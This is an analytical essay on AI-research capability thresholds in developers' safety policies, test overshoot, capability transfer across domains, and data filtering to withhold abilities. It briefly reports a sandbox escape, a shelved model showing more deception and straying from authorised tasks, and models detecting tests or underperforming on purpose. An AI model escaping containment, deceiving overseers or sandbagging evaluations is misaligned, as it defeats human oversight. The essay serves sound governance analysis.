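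A tripwire's warning sign has to appear before the danger does. If the danger is an AI system that can build its own successor without people, a useful sign might be that it can do a junior researcher's job. Finding out that it has already built a successor would come too late. A test has to detect the sign in the company's strongest model, released or not. The company also has to decide how it will respond before it runs the test, because once the result is in, everyone will know what the company would lose by halting. Someone with enough authority to overrule colleagues who want to continue has to carry out the response.

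The tripwire works only if all four of these conditions hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual ways of testing models. The cheapest is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer can check whether it has a particular skill that experts think is a bottleneck to causing serious harm. If it does, the developer can simulate most of the dangerous activity from start to finish, which takes much longer. Testing therefore gets slower and more expensive as models approach a threshold. The Forum also recommends keeping the staff who test models separate from those who build them, and making someone clearly accountable for acting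 on the results.

### The thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, one of its thresholds was an ability, namely whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. The version in force since July 2026 uses a speed instead. As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

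1. It observes or expects capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Models can't max out a threshold on the speed of progress as they can a benchmark, but such a threshold doesn't limit how capable they become. A company that improved its models at 1.9 times the old rate for four years would make 7.6 years' worth of progress without reaching the threshold. Measuring the speed also takes months of data, though the words "or expects" allow the company to act on a forecast.

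Anthropic used that allowance on 10 November 2026, when it declared in an amendment to its share sale prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document describing that model's tests, dated the previous day. In the system card, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. This is the right order of events for a tripwire, because the company declared the threshold met before it had seen a model that met it.

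According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list covering security, alignment, safeguards and policy. At its threshold for sabotage by AI, it commits to describing its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Neither commitment stops the company from training a stronger model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went further on paper. Its April 2025 version has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it enables generational improvements, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. High calls for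 stronger security, and at Critical OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The second criterion for Critical could be confirmed very late. If "several months" means four, progress at five times the 2024 pace would add as much capability as 20 months at the 2024 pace before anyone confirmed that the company had reached the level. The superhuman scientist is meant to be the earlier sign, but it is much harder to define. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, which it can repeat often, and then experts investigate more slowly. A group of safety staff advises on the result, and the company's leaders decide.

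The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. A model reaches the lower one when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. DeepMind runs tests intended to warn it before a model reaches a level. Once a model does, the company reviews a written argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing it, and in some cases before using it widely in-house.

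AI development would reach these thresholds at quite different times. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one, although the two companies measure from different starting points.

### How far a model can overshoot

Capability keeps rising between tests. If it doubles every D months and the tests are T months apart, a model that was just under the threshold at one test can exceed it at the next by a factor of up to

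2^(T / D)

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. On its original chart this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, with tests six months apart, a model can pass a tripwire and reach up to 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the tripwire's task length before the next test. If the length doubled twice as fast, that factor would be squared, to 2^3, or 8.

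| Capability doubles every | Largest overshoot with tests 6 months apart | Median overshoot | Gap between tests that keeps the overshoot below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 10 weeks |
| 2 months | 8 | 2.8 | 5 weeks |

The median holds if the model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any time between the two tests. If progress speeds up halfway through the interval, from doubling every four months to every two, the largest overshoot is a factor of 4.8.

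Six months is a realistic gap for a thorough review. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, covered February to July (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company also tests individual models around their release, which shortens the gap, but even successive releases can differ greatly in ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes two Claude models released two and a half months apart. Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours, and Opus 4.6 was estimated to do the same for tasks that take about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

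The overshoot, the time it takes to react and the error in measurement together determine how far below the feared level the tripwire has to be:

tripwire = dangerous level / (m × 2^((T + R) / D))

R is the number of months between running a test and stopping. The factor m is how many times greater the model's true ability might be than its measured ability. Suppose a company wants to stop before AI can complete research projects that would take a person 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. It tests every six months, needs two months to analyse the result and halt, and can measure ability perfectly, so m is 1. The tripwire has to be at 250 hours if ability doubles every four months, and at about 63 hours if it doubles every two.

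The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its true ability could plausibly have been 5.5 times the estimate. With m at 5.5, the tripwire falls to 45 hours at the slower pace and 11 hours at the faster one, which would already have required the company to stop at Opus 4.6.

At the faster pace, monthly tests would raise the tripwire from 11 hours to about 64. Most of the remaining margin is for measurement error, which more frequent testing with the same tasks does little to reduce. Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length, so these figures illustrate how a margin grows and are not recommended limits.

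### Models that outgrow their tests

Many developers justify continuing development by showing that a model falls short of a dangerous ability. To show this, they need tasks the model fails, and a saturated test has too few of them.

METR had this problem when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and that METR described measurements in that range as unstable. Five tasks are too few to rule out substantial ability at that length, even if a model fails them all. A model that succeeds on 45% of such tasks still has a 5% chance of failing five in a row.

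New tasks take a lot of time and money to make. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 32 hours each and paid two specialists to attempt every one, it would need 3,200 hours of their work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the project took eight months, models doubling their ability every four months would have doubled it twice by the end.

In its November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, which are especially relevant to automated AI research. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models' ability on tasks that a program can check kept rising exponentially. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the change but thinks a fuller understanding will take much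 more work.

Current models clearly fail the judgement tasks, which is no longer true of the older tasks. These failures suggest that the models can't yet run a whole research programme alone. The judgement tasks have drawbacks as a tripwire, because people have to grade them and may disagree, and a model could speed up research dangerously while people still supply the judgement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR-style extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks their models complete inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated estimates for comparable models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

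This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 100-hour score can do 100 hours of ordinary research. The choice of measure also affects when a tripwire stops development. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 equals 20 months of progress, so two companies with the same threshold in hours could stop more than a year and a half apart if one used benchmarks and the other used its own staff's work.

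Anthropic had similar trouble testing against its own thresholds. By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated the tests that the company had used to show that its models couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers, who judged that the model couldn't do the job. METR criticised this survey for its coarse questions and small sample, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because models had saturated its best tests.

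METR thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it published its review on 5 November. Brinsa explains that in the private version of the August report, the central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

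The estimate was so close to the threshold that the result depended largely on how the company chose to describe its uncertainty. Outsiders learned of the possible crossing almost four months after the date of the models. In that time, ability would have risen 1.9-fold if it doubled every four months, or 3.6-fold if it doubled every two.

Models may also detect a test or perform below their real ability, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both among the limitations of its assessment.

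### What companies did with their promises

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to put specified safeguards in place before it deployed or stored a model that had passed certain thresholds. For some thresholds, the company was also prepared to pause training. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause training unilaterally.

AINews reports that Anthropic changed the policy partly because it had come to think that a single company might be unable to achieve certain safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks by states. The original policy had also assumed that governments would recognise the growing risks and respond collectively, and the new version took account of what they had actually done. Anthropic still credited the old policy with speeding up work on its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stronger protections. This is some evidence that a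 tripwire can make a company prepare safeguards earlier, even if it later drops the promise to stop.

Critics saw the new version as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic had expressly stated in it that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But those provisions made the old tripwire weaker than many people believed.

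Anthropic lists further versions, 3.1 to 3.3, between April and May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. On average, a new version appeared about every five weeks, several times as often as the risk reports. A revision does not necessarily loosen the policy, and the company later declared that it had met the new threshold for AI research. But a promise that the company can rewrite this often provides little assurance about what will happen a year later.

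OpenAI paused work in September after a sandbox escape, which was a clear signal but came only after at least one safeguard had failed. The same month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

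Both stops set OpenAI back, which is evidence against the view that companies will always ignore their own alarms. But the stops were temporary, and neither limited how capable OpenAI's next model could be. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the report. The shelved model had failed a test of behaviour, so a successor could go ahead if it behaved better, however capable it was.

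In September, Amodei called more broadly for the industry to slow down. According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In November he proposed legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

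His company, Anthropic, left the pacing ideas out of a draft federal safety bill that it shared with congressional offices and that was leaked. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, saying the ideas were so new that the company was still working on whether and how to write them as policy. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

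The companies do have one agreement to build on, the White House accord on superintelligence. According to a post by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes, AI labs agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer. Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could further those goals, but he still only hopes the field will agree on common limits. The accord, as he describes it, gives companies a reason to negotiate a shared tripwire but does not include one.

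### Whether one company's tripwire can hold

A halt by one company delays frontier development only for as long as that company's lead lasts. If the leader is three months ahead and stops at its tripwire, the next company reaches the same level three months later and, if it has no tripwire, continues past it. Three months may be useful for testing, and the halt also leaves rivals with less to imitate. But each further month of the halt harms the company that stopped and does less to delay everyone else.

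Even if a company that stops alone doesn't hold back the frontier, it removes the danger posed by its own next model. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance is 18.5%, and it falls to 14.3% if one of them stops. But if the company that stops is unusually careful, with a 2% chance, and the other three have an 8% chance each, the total falls only from 23.7% to 22.1%. The careful company might do more good by continuing if it could use its position to make the others even slightly safer.

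This argument is convenient for whoever makes it, since every company can regard itself as the careful one. It also assumes that staying at the frontier makes rivals safer, but it could instead make them hurry, which would raise the 8%.

A company can get around part of the problem by promising to stop if its main rivals stop too, so that it can keep its promise without falling behind. But each company can then wait for the others to stop first. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their tripwires. A shared tripwire therefore needs someone who can check that all the companies are keeping to it.

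Evaluators working inside the companies can do some of this checking, and the terms they work under have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the later assessment of research speed, METR's staff saw internal data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

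That change matters for a tripwire because METR could announce that a threshold might have been crossed when the company's public report suggested otherwise. Readers still had to take most of the evidence on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested.

State laws give some of these promises legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois will add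 annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Audits and fines make it harder for a company to ignore a tripwire quietly, but companies still choose their own thresholds and responses. Under SB 53, a developer can change an inconvenient threshold as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

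## Whether capabilities rise together across domains

The companies' tripwires for AI research watch for one kind of ability. A domain-specific ceiling would limit that ability and leave a model free to improve at medicine, law or ordinary programming. Developers and their customers would lose much less than under a limit on everything. The main argument against such a ceiling goes like this:

1. Abilities in different domains share causes, such as general training and widely useful ways of reasoning.
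2. Raising the permitted abilities therefore raises the forbidden one too.
3. AI research in particular draws on coding, mathematics and planning, which people want for ordinary purposes.
4. A ceiling on AI research will therefore either hold back those ordinary abilities as well or fail.

The underlying disagreement goes back at least to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could make one system better at nearly everything. Hanson expected ability to come from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, built up slowly by many people. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI system would at some point generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. If Hanson is right, a developer could leave out the tools and knowledge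 specific to AI research. That may not work if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because AI research may then need little that other fields don't.

### One factor behind many test scores

Researchers look for shared causes by checking whether the models that do well on one test also do well on others. They usually use principal component analysis, which puts every test on the same scale and then finds the first component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If this component explains a large share of the variance, a single number captures most of the differences between models.

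When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 unrelated tests that comes to 8%. For 12 tests with correlations of 0.79, it comes to 81%.

Real scores look much more like the second case. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, but they did not form a separate group. A model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks predicted about 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four.

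Earlier analyses found similar results, though the share of variance explained depends on the models and tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variance among models that had only been pretrained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put that share at almost 70% and allowed for two smaller factors. On human intelligence tests, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%.

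Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports the lowest figure, with the first component explaining about half the variance. A much weaker second component separated models good at using computers and tools from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all versions of Claude. It was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. This is weak evidence that a developer can push some abilities ahead of others.

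### Shared causes and shared aims

These analyses compare different models, but a domain-specific ceiling depends on what happens within one model when its developer trains some abilities and not others. A high correlation across models doesn't show whether training one ability improves another. If mathematics and coding training never helped each other, but every developer split its budget equally between them, developers with larger budgets would still produce models that scored higher on both. One component would explain nearly all the variance in scores, even though any developer could have dropped coding without making its model worse at mathematics.

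Models may be good at many things because developers pay for each ability separately, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, or because one underlying ability drives them all, the "deep" world. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. In the contingent world, a developer could easily put a ceiling on AI research ability by no longer paying for it, but could lift the ceiling just as easily by paying again.

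Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. On a separate page about benchmark correlations, Epoch AI gives a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different subjects and 0.79 between those from the same subject. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so the small difference between these figures may not mean that subject hardly matters.

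Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variance common to the scores then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because there were so few models, the 95% interval for this change was wide, from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size instead, which reduced the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns included size in a model of the scores, two factors of similar importance replaced the one dominant factor. But converting the scores to a different scale, without including size, produced almost the same split. A similar conversion of Zhu's data raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The number of factors is therefore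 too sensitive to technical choices to be strong evidence by itself.

Controlling for model size can also hide the effect of pretraining compute, which matters for a ceiling because it is a shared cause of many abilities and developers can't easily direct it at one subject. If a developer pretrains a larger model on general text to get better legal advice, the model will probably get better at coding too. Developers have more control over shared aims, because they can choose not to buy training tasks for AI research. The first premise, that abilities share causes, is therefore fairly safe for general pretraining and much less certain for the targeted training that follows.

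Targeted training might even be making abilities in different domains less correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, on four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% once reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is based on only four models, and the best models scored near the maximum on some of those benchmarks, which also weakens correlations.

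### Training on one subject and testing on another

The second premise, that raising permitted abilities raises the forbidden one, is easier to test because researchers can train a model on one subject and measure how its performance on others changes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using either RL or imitation (supervised fine-tuning), in which the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked answers.

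RL raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 13.0% to 55.7%, and imitation raised it to 52.0%. Both methods also raised its score on graduate-level science questions, from 42.6% to more than 55%. On coding, RL raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, but imitation lowered it to 21.9%. Imitation also lowered the model's score on following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal representations and word probabilities much less than imitation did. They also checked more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that, in most of them, the gains in mathematics had not carried over to other subjects.

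For a while this suggested that a developer could choose a training method that keeps improvements in one domain. Two 2026 studies make that look unlikely. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer from imitation when the model went through the mathematics examples once, as in earlier work. When the model went through them eight times, its scores on other subjects dipped, recovered and then passed their starting level. Its coding score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%, although the training set contained no coding or science examples.

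Transfer from coding to mathematics was stronger still. Training a model to imitate worked coding answers raised its AIME score from 14.7% to 60.3%, while imitating worked mathematics answers raised it to 66.0%. Coding examples thus produced 89% of the gain from mathematics examples. In the other direction, mathematics examples produced 60% of the coding gain that coding examples did. Even worked answers from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the AIME score to 41.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model was learning habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Weaker models gained much less and tended to copy the length of the worked answers but not the habits. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

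*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning (RL) with imitation when both get the same amount of data. RL had learned from eight attempts at each problem, while imitation usually learned from one correct answer. When imitation got the same number of attempts, about 138,000, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers, it did about as well as RL on reasoning tests outside mathematics. The larger set contained more of the rare solution methods, which proved useful in those other domains.

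Transfer still isn't dependable, and it sometimes runs backwards. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train two models on the same mathematics problems and tested them on other tasks:

| Test (score, %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
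| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Qwen improved at planning and got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Gemma also learned little mathematics, so it had less to transfer. The planning scores cast doubt on one of Huan and colleagues' most striking results, a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on the same benchmark. Cheng and colleagues measured a starting score of 54.3% for the same pretrained model, so most of the original gain probably reflected how the model answered the test before further training.

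Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. RL makes some strategies more likely, and the shift carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the simplest version of their theory, with one training problem,

change in odds on the new problem = (change in odds on the training problem)^c

Here c measures how much the model's representations of the two problems overlap, and the odds are of choosing a strategy that works on the training problem. Suppose training raises the chance of choosing such a strategy from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 16. If c is 0.5, the odds on the new problem are multiplied by 4, so a 20% chance of choosing such a strategy there rises to 50%. This helps if the new problem calls for the same strategies, but if it calls for different ones, the chance of choosing a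 suitable strategy falls from 80% to 50%.

On this account, how much skill in coding or mathematics transfers to AI research depends on how many strategies they share. Debugging a training script is coding, so almost all of the strategies carry over. Deciding which of two research directions will succeed might share very few strategies with coding or mathematics.

Much of the transfer also seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model by RL on four different subjects in turn. Each raised its score on a mathematics test by about 20 points, which suggests that the mathematical ability was mostly there already. Logic and puzzle skills barely changed with training on anything else. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models fine-tuned on mathematics failed at coding and vice versa. Some of those models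 had no pretraining. So the second premise holds best for systems built on a broad pretrained model, as all the leading ones are.

Abilities can also spread in a self-improving system because earlier models often teach later ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model corrects them. Students improved at mathematics even when every question was about coding, science or following instructions. The teacher's background mattered more than the subject of the questions. If a developer kept AI research out of the questions but used a teacher that was good at it, the student might still gain some of that ability.

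### Specialist systems

Some AI systems are far better than people at one task and can't do anything else. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could only play Go. Chess engines can beat every human player, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences more accurately than anyone could by hand. None of these systems shows signs of developing wider abilities as it improves.

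These systems refute the first premise if it means that high ability in one domain must bring ability in others. Whether abilities share causes depends on how people build the system. AlphaGo learned from positions on a Go board, so it learned only about Go.

A ceiling on AI research calls for a system that can do nearly everything except AI research. AlphaGo can only play Go, so it isn't evidence that anyone can build such a system. It does suggest another way to stay under the ceiling, which is to meet ordinary needs with many separate specialist systems and not build a general one. A hospital could use one program to read scans and a drug company could use another to predict protein structures, and neither would help design a better language model.

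The approach fails for coding, because a model that specialises in coding has much of the skill needed for AI research. Developers would also lose a lot by giving up general models. Epoch AI notes that models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook the specialised language systems of their day. Customers who want one assistant for many tasks won't readily go back to dozens of separate programs, so this ceiling would do badly on the incentive test.

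### Strong models with poor research judgement

Today's general models are also more uneven than their benchmark scores imply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, along with leading results in software engineering and science. Those abilities rose together, though OpenAI had invested heavily in all of them. The model's ability to judge research did not improve as much.

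*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good AI safety proposal from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

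The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest agents available, did about as well as guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so luck could explain almost every model's result, and the models can't be reliably ranked. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that research judgement improves automatically as coding and mathematics improve.

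This weakens the second premise, because large gains in permitted abilities produced no clear gain in this ability. It also qualifies the third, because AI research draws on coding, mathematics and planning but needs something else as well. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method also suggested this. *TastyBench*, an early attempt at a similar measurement, asked models which of two papers would gather citations faster. Models close to the frontier did poorly here too, although the researchers who built the test suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste.

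One reason not to build a ceiling on this gap is that part of it may be a correctable habit. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals on the same question put too much weight on how directly each one addresses it. That habit would be much easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

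Other gaps have closed very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to R&D World, every frontier model tested at its launch scored below 1%, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% using OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The organisation behind the test had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could solve the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched human players on that measure too. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the jump came from general improvement and how much from training aimed at tasks of this kind.

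### How much of the argument survives

A developer who merely avoids training a general model to do AI research should still expect it to get better at AI research, but more slowly than if it were trained to. This claim is better supported than the stronger one that a ceiling on AI research must restrain every capability or fail. The stronger claim would follow if every improvement in coding or mathematics produced an equal improvement in AI research, but the evidence shows that transfer is partial, uneven and sometimes negative.

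The fraction of progress that carries over from permitted training determines how long the ceiling lasts. If direct training would bring a model to the forbidden level in 12 months, permitted training that delivers 60% of the progress, as mathematics examples did for coding in Ren and colleagues' experiment, would get it there in 20 months. At 10%, it would take ten years. In both cases the ceiling only slows the model down, but slowing it to ten years might be worthwhile. For the engineering side of AI research, the fraction seems likely to be near the high end, since most of that work is ordinary programming. For judgement about what to study, current results are compatible with a fraction close to zero.

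A ceiling on research judgement alone would be the most practical kind, because it would not restrict coding or mathematics. It would also restrain progress less, since Anthropic has probably doubled its pace of research while people still supplied the judgement. Under such a ceiling, people would continue to supply it, but AI could still speed up research until human attention became the limit.

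Developers also have legitimate reasons to train the missing judgement. Baig and colleagues built their test partly because they think automated safety research may become necessary if people can't keep up with other AI research. A model that can pick out the best safety proposal might well be better at choosing how to make a model more capable. Developers also train judgement on the same kind of data used to measure it, which consists of pairs of proposals and human preferences. To set a firmer limit than avoiding such training, a developer would have to prevent the ability from forming, or remove it afterwards, without damaging the model's coding and mathematics.

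## Withholding one capability from an otherwise able system

Developers can try to limit one ability by leaving the relevant material out of training, removing the knowledge afterwards, building a narrower kind of system, or blocking access to the ability. These methods work best on hazardous facts, which a model learns from a small amount of specialised text. The ability to do AI research is harder to withhold, and a system that keeps learning can learn what its developer left out.

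### Leaving material out of the training data

Data filtering takes place before pretraining. The developer trains a classifier, a small program that recognises text about the unwanted subject, and uses it to score the training text. The developer then discards whatever scores above a threshold and pretrains a new model on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more text about the unwanted subject, but also more harmless text.

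*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on weapons-related biology, using questions that are harmless in themselves. The stricter filter discarded every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and kept those it classed as harmless. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

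The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps. The best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much training.

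This is a strong result for a model whose weights anyone can download. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good text might be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also weak for their size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much more capable model could infer the missing facts.

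An Anthropic experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on tests of harmless capabilities. The researchers didn't test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

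The classifier that best recognised harmful text in artificial examples did badly on real training data. When the researchers added it as a second check, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. A developer may therefore have to pretrain a model to find out whether a filter works.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless page can contain one revealing sentence. They tried to withhold medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Training ignored the model's errors on medical tokens, so the model never learned to predict them. In a stricter version, they also hid those tokens from the model by replacing them with a blank marker.

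With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained on filtered data scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

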